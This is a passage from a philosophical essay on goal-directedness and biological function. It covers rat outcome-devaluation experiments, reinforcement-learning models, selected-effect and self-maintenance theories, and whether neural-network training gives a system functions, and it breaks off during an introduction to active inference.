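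Taken strictly, the analysis implies that plants, simple animals and machines have no goals. Woodfield avoided this by allowing for inner states analogous to wants and beliefs. Nagel replied that the analogy fails for a tadpole developing into a frog. He considered this a genuine goal-directed process, but saw no useful comparison between the tadpole's genetic material and a desire or belief. Okasha agrees with him about the tadpole.

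Someone who holds the representational view could accept that the tadpole has no goal. The analogy also has a more general problem, which is that almost any two things are alike in some way. The gap between a thermostat's set temperature and the room's temperature resembles a want in that it keeps the heater running until the room is warm, but it differs in nearly every other way. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, suggests looking for a shared formal structure, much as anatomists compare the eyes of different species. That would give the analogy some content, but Woodfield's critics could still ask which shared structures matter.

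### Mayr's programs

Mayr wanted to count the tadpole as goal-directed without comparing it to a person. *The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr, 1992) defines a process as teleonomic if it owes its goal-directedness to a program, meaning coded or prearranged information that controls the process and leads it towards a goal. The program is material and exists before the process begins. Mayr avoids backward causation because the goal "does not lie in the future, but is coded in the program".

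Mayr thinks that natural selection produced these programs, and he distinguishes them by how much experience adds to them. A closed program, such as those that seem to control most insect instincts, is fully specified in the DNA. An open program has gaps that experience fills. A gosling, for example, inherits the tendency to follow a parent but learns early in life what to follow. According to Mayr, rivers that reach the sea and hot iron that cools have endpoints but no goals, because natural laws alone produce these changes.

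He also denies that feedback is essential. Feedback makes a process more precise, but in his view what matters is the mechanism that starts it. His account therefore suits simple anticipation better than the 1943 classification does. A tree that stops growing as the days shorten can be running a program even if nothing corrects it when winter comes early.

But it is doubtful that such a program represents a goal. Mayr says that a program contains a blueprint of the goal as well as instructions for using it. Yet the tree needs only an instruction to stop growing below a certain day length, and nothing in that instruction has to stand for winter or survival. Unless Mayr drops the requirement that the goal be represented, he needs evidence that the tree also has a blueprint. He admits that biologists know little about the genetic basis of these programs and infer them from what organisms do.

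Nagel objected to an earlier version of this account. He found the idea of an open program obscure and, as Suppes reports, hard to apply in practice. He also pointed out that a program can control something that has no goal, such as the knee-jerk reflex. Mayr answered that many reflexes do have goals, such as the blink when something comes towards the eye, but that the knee jerk seems to be an irrelevant property of certain nerves. Inherited instructions presumably help to build the nerves for both reflexes, so Mayr seems to be using usefulness, rather than the presence of a program, to decide which one has a goal.

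Nagel's main objection was that people recognise goals by watching behaviour, and nobody can see the program. Suppes (1980), in a review of Nagel's *Teleology Revisited*, agreed with him. Okasha replies that Nagel confuses what goal-directedness is with how people detect it. This reply is convincing, because people could recognise gold by its colour and weight long before they knew about atoms, even though its atomic structure is what makes it gold.

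Okasha calls Mayr's genetic program at best a metaphor, because the activity of genes depends heavily on their surroundings and the genome is not a fixed store of instructions. He would still keep the idea of an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. If the processes that people call goal-directed have no such state in common, he thinks they are not a natural kind, and people may be projecting goals onto them.

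Chemists can tell whether a metal is gold by examining its structure, without relying on its colour. To apply this view, investigators similarly need a way to tell whether a system represents a goal, beyond noticing that it behaves as if it had one. They also need to know what a representation must do to be a goal, which is not obvious when the system makes predictions.

### Expecting a result without aiming at it

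The forecasting controller in the greenhouse may contain both a forecast of 12 °C and a setting of 15 °C. Both can represent future temperatures, but the controller works only towards the setting. So a system can represent a future outcome without having it as a goal. This conclusion is harder to accept under active inference, which treats goals as predictions.

Paglieri and the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (2006) define a goal as an anticipatory internal representation that has the potential and the function of governing an agent's behaviour to make the represented state real. Behaviour can serve an end without any such representation. Castelfranchi (2011) calls agents that only respond to stimuli "goal-oriented" but not "goal-directed". Their behaviour has useful effects that may explain why it persists, but nothing inside them represents those effects. The tree and the light-wired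 heater both seem to be goal-oriented in this sense.

Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, also describes a mechanism that represents a result without aiming at it. This mechanism, which he calls an anticipatory classifier, is a rule that links a condition to an action and an expected result. For example, a red light triggers a driver to brake, and with the braking comes an expectation that the car will slow down. If the car slows as expected, the rule gets stronger.

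When a goal governs behaviour, this order is reversed. The agent starts from a gap between the goal and the world, and only then looks for an action. A person can switch between the two mechanisms. A learner driver decides to stop at red lights, and with practice the stopping becomes automatic. If an ambulance then comes up behind with its siren on, the driver has to think again about what to do.

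Castelfranchi uses this distinction to deny that people aim at every benefit they expect. An honest woman may expect to avoid feeling guilty, and the lack of guilt may even strengthen her honest habits, but her goal is usually to be honest. In *For a science of layered mechanisms*, Castelfranchi (2014) asks whether neuroscience will be able to distinguish a brain state that merely predicts a benefit from one that serves as a goal. In his view, the expected results that motivate an action are those necessary and sufficient for it. This suggests testing whether the action stops when the result is made unattractive.

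### The rat and the spoiled food

Psychologists have done this experiment with rats for decades and call it outcome devaluation. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food and knows that pressing produces it, or because past rewards have made pressing an automatic response to the lever. The behaviour looks the same in both cases. The two explanations predict different behaviour if, while the rat is away from the lever, the experimenter makes it dislike the food.

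Adams and Dickinson (1981) reported two experiments of this kind in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another food whether or not they pressed. In the first experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the second they alternated within each session. The experimenters then gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods by making them ill after they ate it. For one group this was the food they had earned, and for a control group it was the free food. Finally, the experimenters returned the rats to the lever and delivered no food.

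In both experiments, the rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed the lever less than the control rats. The control rats had also been ill and had also come to dislike a food from the experiment, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have connected the lever with the particular food it produced.

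Dickinson later turned this into two criteria. As Okasha explains them, an action is goal-directed only if it depends on whether the animal currently wants the outcome and on whether the action causes that outcome. Okasha thinks the second criterion is too strict, because an animal could act on a want without being able to learn what causes what.

In 1982 Adams reported that practice can change the result. Some of his rats had made 100 rewarded presses before he paired the food with illness, and others had made 500. The aversion reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second, which went on pressing for food it no longer wanted. An aversion also tends to have more effect when the food depends on the number of presses than when it depends mostly on how much time has passed.

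Psychologists have found it hard to produce the same change in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and two colleagues had volunteers press buttons for snacks and then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. After one day of training, the volunteers pressed less for that snack, but after three days they did not. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that failed to show that more training makes people less sensitive to the value of an outcome, including two attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment. Four laboratories tried again together, and in 2022 Eva Pool and colleagues reported that the amount of training had no overall effect.

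One explanation is that people form habits but usually override them. In an experiment that Robert Hardwick and colleagues published in 2019, volunteers practised pressing a key for each symbol they saw, and then learned that the correct keys for some symbols had changed. They pressed the new keys when they had enough time, but those who had practised for days tended to press the old ones when they had to respond very quickly. If this explanation is right, someone can pass the devaluation test and still have a habit, because passing shows only that a representation of the outcome controlled their behaviour on that occasion.

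### What a stored value leaves out

A habit does not have to be a blind reflex. It can depend on a prediction, and one well-developed theory of how an animal might learn such a prediction comes from computer science. In temporal-difference learning, the learner stores a value *V(s)* for each state *s*, which estimates how much reward will follow from that state. When it moves from *s* to the next state *s′* and receives a reward *r*, it calculates an error:

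δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the outcome is better than the stored value *V(s)*, δ is positive and the learner raises *V(s)* by a fraction of δ. If the outcome is worse, the learner lowers *V(s)*.

In the rat's case, the first state is pressing the lever and the next is having a pellet in the tray. Eating the pellet gives a reward of 10 and ends the trial. Suppose γ is 0.9, the learner corrects half of each error, and both values start at 0. On the first trial, pressing brings no reward and leads to a state with a value of 0, so the value of pressing stays at 0. Eating produces an error of 10, so the value of the pellet rises to 5. On the second trial, pressing leads to a state with a value of 5, which produces an error of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of pressing rises to 2.25. Over many trials, the value of the pellet approaches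 10, the value of pressing approaches 9, and the errors approach 0. If grooming has a value of 2, the learner then presses the lever rather than grooming.

Now the experimenter takes the lever away and makes the rat ill whenever it eats a pellet, until the pellet is worth −5. The rule corrects only the states the learner passes through, and the rat has not pressed the lever during this time. The value of pressing is therefore still 9, so the rat presses the lever when it is returned.

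The example also shows why the experimenters deliver no food during the test. Without food, the first press leads to nothing, and the error is −9. The value of pressing drops to 4.5, then 2.25, then about 1.1 after the third press, so the rat starts grooming. A rat in the control group does the same. But if pellets arrived, the first press would lead to a state worth −5. The value of pressing would fall to 2.25 and then, after a second press, below 0, while a control rat would keep pressing. The groups would differ even though the learner had never connected the lever with the pellet before the test.

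A learner that represents outcomes instead stores one record that pressing produces a pellet and another of what a pellet is worth, and it combines them when it chooses. After the illness, it calculates that pressing is worth 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, which is less than grooming is worth, so it does not press at all. It behaves like Adams and Dickinson's rats, but more consistently, whereas the learner that stores values behaves like the rats that Adams trained for 500 presses.

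On the representational view, the learner that stores only values makes predictions but does not pursue a goal. Its stored value of 9 carries information about what will probably follow, and during training its pressing suits that outcome. But the value would also be 9 if the lever had delivered water that the rat valued as much as the pellet. Nothing that makes the rat press represents the pellet, so the rat is not pressing in order to get one.

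A third design falls between these two. In 1993 Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation, in which a learner stores how often it can expect to reach each later state from its current one, with later visits counting for less. To find the value of a state, it multiplies each expectation by what the later state is worth and adds up the results. In the lever case, the stored expectation of reaching the pellet after pressing is 0.9. When the pellet's worth changes from 10 to −5, the value of pressing immediately changes from 9 to −4.5, so this learner passes the devaluation test.

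The successor learner fails when the route to a reward changes. Suppose pressing the lever opens a door to a box on the left, where the pellets are. The experimenter moves the pellets to a box on the right and shows the rat the change by putting it directly into each box. A learner that works through the steps will predict that pressing now leads to an empty box. The successor learner still has its old entry from pressing to pellets, so it keeps pressing until experience corrects the entry. People may rely partly on something similar. In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that volunteers adjusted their choices better when the rewards had changed than when the routes to them had.

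### Whether "represents" is any clearer than "has a goal"

The learner with stored values could be said to pursue reward, since its values estimate future reward and it chooses the action with the highest value. A defender of the representational view can reply that the numbers do not need to stand for anything in order to do this, because the learner would choose the action with the highest number whatever the numbers measured. But the same seems to be true of a person's brain. The cells that are active when a man wants to post a letter affect other cells through their electrical and chemical properties, not through their meaning.

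The best objection to the view is that "represents" may be no clearer than "has a goal". Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept Woodfield's analysis but complain that desire and belief may be as puzzling as the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Tugby, in *Teleology*, doubts that representation is free of purposes, which raises the same worry about circularity as the thermostat did. Paglieri and Castelfranchi's definition is open to this worry because it defines a goal as having the *function* of governing behaviour.

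The devaluation test gives the word some definite content, since it separates systems that behaved identically during training. But it separates them by a further difference in behaviour, so a supporter of the behavioural account could adopt it as one more test of plasticity. If the representational view is right, the test is only evidence of an inner state, and defenders of that view still have to say which inner states count.

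The successor learner shows how hard that is. Its designer knows every number in it and can work out what it will do in any experiment. Two people who agree on all these facts could still disagree about whether it has the pellet as a goal. One may say it does, because it has an entry for pellets and stops pressing when pellets become unpleasant. The other may say it doesn't, because it cannot work out that its old route no longer leads to pellets. Looking inside a system can show what it stores and how it uses what it stores, but people would still have to decide how much of that use is enough to count as having a goal.

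A strict enough standard for representing goals can exclude even people from being goal-directed. In the debate published as *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (McFarland, Montefiore and colleagues, 1989), the ethologist David McFarland questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of a goal. Okasha reports that McFarland went further and called people's belief in their own goal-directedness a delusion produced by natural selection, apparently because he did not believe in mental representations.

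## Function from selection and from self-maintenance

The tree's halt in growth each autumn may have a function but no goal, like a stag's antlers. Its function could be to help the tree survive the winter, even if nothing in the tree represents winter. Some philosophers explain this function by the tree's ancestry, and others by how a living tree maintains itself.

### Being there because of what it does

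In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that to give a thing's function is to explain why the thing is there. Tugby quotes his two conditions: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and if Z is a result of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping is a result of the hearts being there, so pumping blood is the heart's function. Hearts also thump, but thumping is not their function because it is not why animals have them. The definition also fits chairs, which people keep making because they are comfortable to sit on.

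Wright's definition also gives functions to things that have none. In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices chlorine leaking from a split hose and passes out before he can mend it. The split is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas escapes because of the split, so by that definition the split's function is to let out gas.

Ruth Millikan, in 1984, and Karen Neander, in 1991, avoided this result by making a thing's function depend on its history. For Millikan, a thing's function is something done by the ancestors it was copied from, and the thing exists partly because they did it. For Neander, who wrote about organisms in particular, a trait's function is whatever earlier traits of the same type did that led natural selection to favour the genes for it. The split in the hose has no function because it is not a copy of earlier splits that let out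 gas. The tree's halt has one if trees that stopped growing in time survived the cold and left more offspring than trees that did not.

### When a prediction is wrong

Suppose a forester plants seedlings from the south far to the north. The seedlings stop growing when the days shorten to a certain length, which happens later in the north because summer days are longer there. Frost also comes earlier, and it kills the young trees while they are still growing. A chemist could describe this whole process without mentioning a mistake. The selected-effect account adds a standard for judging the response to day length. Trees have that response because it stopped growth before the frost in earlier trees, and in these seedlings it failed to do so.

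These seedlings' response fails because their surroundings are unlike those in which it evolved, not because any part of them is broken. If a damaged light sensor caused the failure, it would be a malfunction on this account. A response can have a function however often it fails. Millikan pointed out that hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, although that is what sperm are for. Similarly, an alarm call can be for warning of hawks even if most calls are false alarms, as long as the few true ones explain why the birds still call.

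But history often leaves the standard unclear. Okasha notes that choosing one effect in a long causal chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention. The response failed in the northern seedlings if it is for stopping growth before the frost, but worked as it should if it is for stopping growth at a certain day length. In a similar case, Millikan and Neander agree about how the frog evolved but disagree about whether it is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet, as it will at any small, dark thing that moves. Millikan holds that the signal in the frog's brain stands for food, so the frog is mistaken. Neander holds that the signal stands for something small, dark and moving, so the frog is right.

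### Wright's plankton

The freshwater plankton in Wright's example move up and down each day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought experiments with artificial lights could show that constant light is the goal of this movement, but he believed its function was to keep the oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha points out that oxygen is unlikely to be the reason. The leading explanation is that the movement helps the plankton avoid predators.

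On either explanation, a behaviour can reach its goal without serving its function. If someone hangs a lamp over a tank with no fish in it, the plankton sink until the light is as dim as usual. They reach their goal, but sinking does not save them from anything. Trestman likewise distinguishes an animal's goal from the evolutionary function of its behaviour.

The example also shows that anticipation can belong to the function alone. The plankton only react to light, moving when the water brightens until it is dim again. In doing so they anticipate fish, because they leave the bright water before a fish attacks.

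Wright concluded that a function could either merely accompany a goal or result from reaching it. Okasha accepts the first possibility but doubts the second, because if reaching a goal leads to a benefit, then reaching the goal also helps the animal survive and has an equal claim to be the function. The plankton may be an awkward case for Okasha, since their safety presumably results from the dim water hiding them from fish. Keeping to dim water would then be a function as well as a goal, while escaping from fish would still be only a function, as the empty tank shows.

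### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and goes on writing philosophy. Davidson used the case to make a point about thought, denying that Swampman could recognise the friends because it had never met them.

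Critics also use the Swampman story against the selected-effect account of function. Swampman's heart pumps as well as Davidson's did, but it is not a copy of any earlier heart, so the account implies that pumping is not the heart's function. If Swampman sees dark clouds and puts up an umbrella, but no rain falls, the account also implies that nothing in him has failed to do its job.

Millikan accepts this result. She was trying to say what functions in the real world are, not what people mean by "function". David Papineau defended a similar reply in 2001. Chemists discovered that actual water is H₂O, and our ability to imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is not H₂O does not refute them. Likewise, an imaginary man with no ancestors does not show that actual hearts get their functions from something other than selection.

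This is a good reply to Swampman, but some real traits seem to have functions without the right history. Tugby borrows Boorse's example of sea turtles, which dig holes for their eggs with flippers that probably did not evolve for digging. Other traits have the right history but no present use, such as the eyes of fish that live in the dark. Peter Godfrey-Smith's 1994 version of the account handles both by counting only recent selection. Turtles that could not dig would have left few young, so selection has probably been maintaining their flippers partly for digging. If sight has not recently helped the fish survive or reproduce, their eyes have lost their function.

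The first tree to stop growing as the days shortened is a harder case for the selected-effect account. Stopping suited the coming winter as well for this tree as for its descendants, but no earlier tree had benefited from it. On this account, the first tree was merely lucky, and the same response became a preparation for winter only in later generations.

### Selection within a lifetime

Animals learn much of what they predict. A pet's genes contain nothing about its owner's car or the sound of a particular tin opener. Garson extended the selected-effect account to cover some of these learned predictions. In his 2017 theory, a function is an activity that helped a thing either to reproduce more than others in its population or to last longer than they did. In a newborn mammal, for example, several nerve fibres connect to each muscle fibre and compete until all but one withdraw. The remaining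 nerve fibre leaves no offspring, but it is still there because of what it did.

If behaviours can compete in this way, learning by trial and error can give them functions. On the representational view, the rats that kept pressing a lever after they stopped wanting the food it had brought were not pressing in order to get that food. But pressing had displaced other behaviours in the box because it brought food, so getting food could still be its function. Swampman would also begin to acquire functions as soon as he began to learn.

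Justine Kingsbury had already raised a difficulty for any account of this kind in 2008. When waves wear down the rocks on a beach, the hard rocks last longer than the soft ones because of their hardness, yet their hardness surely has no function. Garson replies that the rocks do not form a population in the relevant sense, because one rock's survival makes no difference to another's, whereas the nerve fibres compete for the same muscle.

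### Is training a kind of selection?

Garson's condition creates a problem for artificial neural networks. Engineers usually train a network by comparing its prediction with what happened and changing each of its numerical weights a little in the direction that would have reduced the error.

The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, and predicts *w* times its input. Suppose *w* is 1, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 6. The network predicts 2. If the training program uses the squared error, the slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The program multiplies this slope by a small number, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from *w*, which rises from 1 to 1.8. The next prediction is 3.6, which is closer to 6. After many such steps, *w* is very nearly 3.

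This weight did not compete with any others. The program calculated which way to move it and moved it. An engineer could instead have made a hundred networks with different weights, kept the best ten, copied them with small random changes and repeated the process. That would be selection in Garson's sense, and it would also end with a weight near 3. It would be strange if only one of two identical networks had a function, but a selected-effect theorist who already accepts that Swampman's organs have no functions can hardly object to that result.

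Philosophers disagree about whether learning can produce functions. Kingsbury, writing about learning in general, concluded that some of it is selection but much of it is not, so philosophers cannot rely on learning to give beliefs their functions. Nicholas Shea, in 2018, required less. He argued that learning from feedback can produce functions, as natural selection does, because in both cases the results of a behaviour help to stabilise it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued that training can give states inside a language model the function of carrying information about the world. They thought that training on people's preferences does this most clearly, and that training only to predict text may do it in limited areas.

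The case for counting training is strongest once the weight has reached 3. The error is then 0, so the program doesn't change the weight. The weight stays at 3 because of the predictions the network makes with it, which meets Wright's first condition. But the split hose met that condition too. The difference seems to be persistence. If the network's predictions became wrong, the program would move the weight until they were right again, whereas nothing would adjust the split if it stopped leaking. If this difference is what matters, the network gets its function from a training process that is itself directed at an outcome somebody chose.

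Even if training counts as a kind of selection that gives a model a function, that function may not be the one people expect. A language model trained only to predict text may complete a sentence from a flat-earth pamphlet with a falsehood. If the pamphlet continues that way, the model has done what its training selected it to do.

### Closure of constraints

A doctor who finds a clot blocking an artery can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing how clotting evolved. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) uses clotting to explain how such mistakes are possible. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, cannot detect injury directly. They respond to a short repeated sequence in collagen, a protein they reliably touch when a vessel is damaged. Because this sequence is only a sign of injury, platelets can start a clot where the body does not need one. Hill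 and colleagues find out what a part is for by asking what changes when it is altered or missing.

This needs an account of what makes a change bad for the body. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno looked for one in how an organism maintains itself. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) worked out what kind of self-maintenance the account requires.

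In a much simplified cell, food flows in and waste flows out, so the matter in the cell is soon replaced. Certain structures that direct the flow remain, such as an enzyme that turns food into the fatty molecules of the cell's membrane. The reaction uses up the food but leaves the enzyme as it was. Mossio and Bich call the enzyme a constraint, meaning something that shapes a process without being used up by it, at least in the time the process takes.

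Over a longer time the enzyme wears out, and the cell's ribosomes, which build proteins, have to make new copies of it. The ribosomes can do so only because the membrane keeps them and their raw materials together. The membrane in turn loses molecules, and it lasts only because the enzyme keeps supplying more. Mossio and Bich call this mutual dependence closure of constraints.

The enzyme's function is its part in this arrangement, making molecules for the membrane. Closure also gives a standard for success and failure. If the enzyme stops working, the cell starts to lose the things that produce the enzyme, and it will cease to exist unless something makes up for the loss. According to Mossio and Bich, an organism's goal is just the conditions of its own existence. A knife, by contrast, is for cutting, which does not keep the knife in existence.

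A causal cycle alone does not make a system self-maintaining. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes, and lake water rises to form clouds, which bring more rain. But the water cycle does not create the slope that makes the river run downhill. Mossio and Bich concede that a river cuts its bed deeper, but the water would still circulate if it did not. In a cell, by contrast, the constraints that direct the flow exist only because the flow helps to rebuild them.

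Mossio and Bich object that the selected-effect account overlooks the individual organism. Natural selection works on organisms that already maintain themselves, and they think purpose starts with this self-maintenance. Tugby reports a more conciliatory suggestion from Garson, who distinguishes why a trait is there from what it does. Each account might answer one of these questions.

Theories of closure have difficulty explaining preparation for the future. A heart's pumping keeps the body alive now, and the living body maintains the heart. But when a seedling stops growing in its first autumn, the halt has not yet helped to keep anything alive. Mossio and Bich remark that theories of closure avoid backward causation by leaving time out of the description, but here the order of events matters. Sperm raise a related problem, because they do nothing to keep alive the animal that makes them.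 In 2011, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno addressed this by treating parents and offspring as parts of one self-maintaining system that extends over generations. The same approach would give the seedling's halt a function, because its parent's halt kept the parent alive to produce the seed. But the halt would then get its function from the seedling's ancestry after all.

### Goals that come and go

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour, starting with habits. Repeating a behaviour strengthens the habit, which in turn guides later behaviour. A single self-sustaining habit is more like a parasite than a person, but a person's habits also support and limit one another. Together they form a way of life that the person's actions can strengthen or damage. The most general goal is to keep this network of habits going, and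 particular goals are nested inside it.

On this account, as on Heylighen's, a particular goal is an attractor, and nothing in the agent has to encode it. Barandiaran and Rama see two problems with defining goals only as attractors. First, if a goal is simply wherever a system ends up, no system can ever fail, and every animal's main goal is to die. Second, people stop pursuing a goal once they reach it. Barandiaran and Rama therefore treat goals as temporary attractors that form, guide behaviour and then dissolve. They compare this to a ball rolling on an elastic sheet and changing the slopes that guide it.

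Barandiaran and Rama illustrate the nesting of goals with a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. He finds none in the fridge, the larder or the nearest shop, so he pursues the same goal by trying a café. If every way failed, he would give up the ginger ale and look for something else that served his larger goal of feeling at home among his friends. They consider this response to failure a large part of what makes behaviour purposive. A faulty washing machine may run the same programme repeatedly, but its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the clothes are clean.

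Barandiaran and Rama's main evidence is a mistake that babies make. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and a baby of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds, the baby reaches for A again. The mistake is more likely after more trials at A, and babies who search standing up do better than babies who search sitting down. Babies make the mistake much less often when they only have to look. Barandiaran and Rama follow the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who explain the mistake as a competition between the habit of reaching for A and the memory of the toy at B. The error is a failure of coordination within the baby, so an observer can call it an error without appealing to evolution.

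The experiments support the claim that reaching depends on posture and habit as well as on what the baby knows. They are weaker evidence that the goal of finding the toy is an unrepresented attractor, because one of the two pulls comes from a memory of where the toy is. Barandiaran and Rama do not really rule out representation. They require that an action's possible successes and failures be implied at every moment of the action, and they allow that some theorists will explain this by representations of the future and others by dispositions. Their account would not give the tree a goal either, because the tree has no network of habits and does not try another way of surviving if it stops growing too late.

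### Who benefits?

In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) argues that self-maintenance does not explain purpose. One objection concerns autopoiesis, or self-production, a theory of life that Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the early 1970s. The theory influenced the work on closure. Suppose molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. The set produces more of itself, but nobody thinks it does so for its own sake. The new molecules are different from the old ones, and "the set" is only an abstraction.

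Maturana and Varela excluded such reactions because the molecules do not make their own container. García-Valdecasas finds this arbitrary, since their theory is about how processes are organised, not what they are made of. Closure gives a better reason to care about the container, because a glass beaker, like the slope under the river, directs the process but does not depend on it. If a chemical network did produce all the constraints it needed, Mossio and Bich would accept that it had a purpose, but they expect that such a network would have to be complex enough to be close to being alive.

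García-Valdecasas also objects that closure does not identify anyone who benefits. A heart is necessary both for moving oxygen round the body and for heart attacks. To call the first effect its function, he thinks, one has to say that the effect is good for somebody. A collection of constraints that support one another is not yet an individual for whom things can go well or badly.

Mossio and Bich can answer the point about heart attacks, because a heart attack does not help to maintain the body that maintains the heart. It is harder to settle whether the body is also a beneficiary, but García-Valdecasas's solution is not obviously better. He adopts the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's theory of teleodynamics, in which the beneficiary is the whole that a system's processes keep intact, which sounds much like an organism with closure. He adds that a higher-order constraint must hold the others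 together, but it isn't clear why a further constraint would make a collection able to benefit.

His remaining objection comes from physics. According to the principle of maximum entropy production, self-organising systems use up the energy differences that drive them as fast as they can. A candle flame, for instance, burns the wax it needs to keep burning. If organisms are systems of this kind, they ought to destroy the conditions of their own existence, and a theory of purpose should explain why they do not.

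Deacon's model of an "autogen" is meant to show how self-sustaining reactions might avoid using up their surroundings. A set of molecules that produce one another also gives off a by-product, which assembles itself into a shell. The shell forms fastest where the reactions are fastest, so it tends to enclose the molecules and keep them from using up what is around them. If the shell breaks, the reactions start again and make a new one. The reactions and the assembly of the shell therefore depend on each other and also limit each other.

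Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, weaken this objection by citing counterexamples to the principle and pointing out that nobody has settled how to draw the boundary of the system whose entropy production is supposed to be at a maximum. They also criticise the autogen model, which they think fails to show what difference an end makes if the constraints already explain everything that a system does. The same question applies to closure. Mossio and Bich could reply that an organism's end just is the continued existence of the organisation that those constraints make up, so it is not an extra cause. That reply will not satisfy anyone who wants the end to have an effect of its own.

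### Do functions depend on goals?

Tugby argues that there can be no function without a goal. He starts from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who suggested in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. This definition covers the turtle's flippers, whatever their history, but it is too broad. Mist contributes to rainbows, for example, but making rainbows is not its function. Tugby therefore counts only contributions to a system's goals. He builds on Boorse's definition, in which a thing performs a function at a given time if what it is doing then contributes to a goal of a goal-directed system. By this definition, even a pocketbook that happens to stop a bullet performs a function on that occasion, although stopping bullets is not what pocketbooks are for.

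If this is right, the tree's halt can be for surviving the winter only if the tree, or something else, has survival as a goal. Selection would explain why the halt is common but would not make it a function. Tugby then needs an account of goals that does not rely on functions, and he bases his on powers, which are real properties directed at the effects they can produce.

Okasha describes a fruit fly that is a problem for this view. In *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome whose genes destroy all the sperm that carry a Y, so these males produce far fewer healthy sperm than others. The trait is bad for the fly, and it evolved because it helps the X chromosome to spread. A selected-effect theorist can easily say what the trait is for. Tugby has to find a goal that the trait serves, and it does not serve the fly's goals. Boorse would allow that a trait can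 serve the goals of genes as well as organisms, but it is harder to believe that a chromosome has a goal than that killing sperm has a function. The example is no easier for a theory of closure, since killing the sperm does nothing to maintain the fly.

### A history without self-maintenance, and the reverse

Suppose a company trains a neural network to forecast frost. One night it wrongly forecasts mild weather, and frost kills a grower's seedlings. If training is a kind of selection, the network has failed to perform its function, just as the southern trees did in the north. On the closure account, forecasting has no function for the network itself, because people repair the computers and pay for the electricity, and the forecasts do not rebuild any part of the network. Barandiaran and Rama would say that the network's makers assigned the forecasting goal from outside. In 2024 Barandiaran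 and Lola Almendros similarly concluded that large language models are not products of their own activity and do not generate their own norms. Tugby can allow that the network has a function, because it contributes to its users' goals.

Suppose that lightning turns a rotten stump into an exact duplicate of a living tree. On the selected-effect account, the duplicate's parts would have no functions, but on the closure account, its roots and leaves would have functions as soon as they began to keep one another alive. A duplicate of an animal would likewise have goals on the closure account as soon as its habits began to support one another.

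Self-maintenance can explain what a heart is for without any history, because the heart is already doing its work, but a preparation has not yet done the work it is for. In its first autumn, the duplicate tree stops growing as the days shorten, though it has never survived a winter and has no parent that did. If it survives this one, it will have its light sensors next year partly because it stopped growing, but so far stopping has not maintained anything. A closure theorist who relies on earlier generations must agree with Millikan and Neander that the tree is merely lucky. One who holds that stopping is already for surviving the winter must appeal to a winter that has not come, or to what stopping would do if winter came.

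## Active inference and goals treated as predictions

Active inference, the theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed, explains animal behaviour roughly as action that makes the animal's own predictions come true. Philosophers often discuss it under the broader name of predictive processing. Suppose the duplicate tree worked this way. In its first autumn, it would contain a prediction that it would be alive in spring, and it would stop growing to make that prediction come true. The prediction would exist before the winter, so the future would not have to act on the present.

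In its boldest form, the theory does not treat goals as a separate kind of state. An animal has predictions, and it acts to make some of them come true. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) criticises this idea and applies it to a hungry rat. On this view, the rat presses the lever because it expects to press it, and it expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry.

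### Two ways to reduce an error

A generative model is a set of probabilities that links possible states of the world to the sensations they would cause. A lizard's model might link sunshine with warm skin and shade with cool skin. A prediction error is the difference between the predicted sensation and the actual one.

Suppose the lizard's model gives warm skin a probability of 0.9 and cool skin a probability of 0.1, and the lizard wakes up cool. It can revise its guess about where it is and infer that it is in the shade, or it can walk into the sun. *Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) gives the opposite example of an animal that is too warm, which can either infer that it is hot or find shade.

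Active inference covers both responses with a single quantity, called free energy:

*F* = −ln *P*(*o*) + *D*[*Q*(*s*) ‖ *P*(*s* | *o*)]

Here *o* is what the lizard senses, and *P*(*o*) is the probability its model assigns to sensing it. The first term, −ln *P*(*o*), is called surprise and measures only how improbable the sensation is. It is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. In the second term, *s* is a possible state of the world, *Q*(*s*) is the lizard's current guess about the state, and *P*(*s* | *o*) is the best guess its model allows once it has sensed *o*. *D* measures how far the current guess is from the best one, and is 0 when they match.

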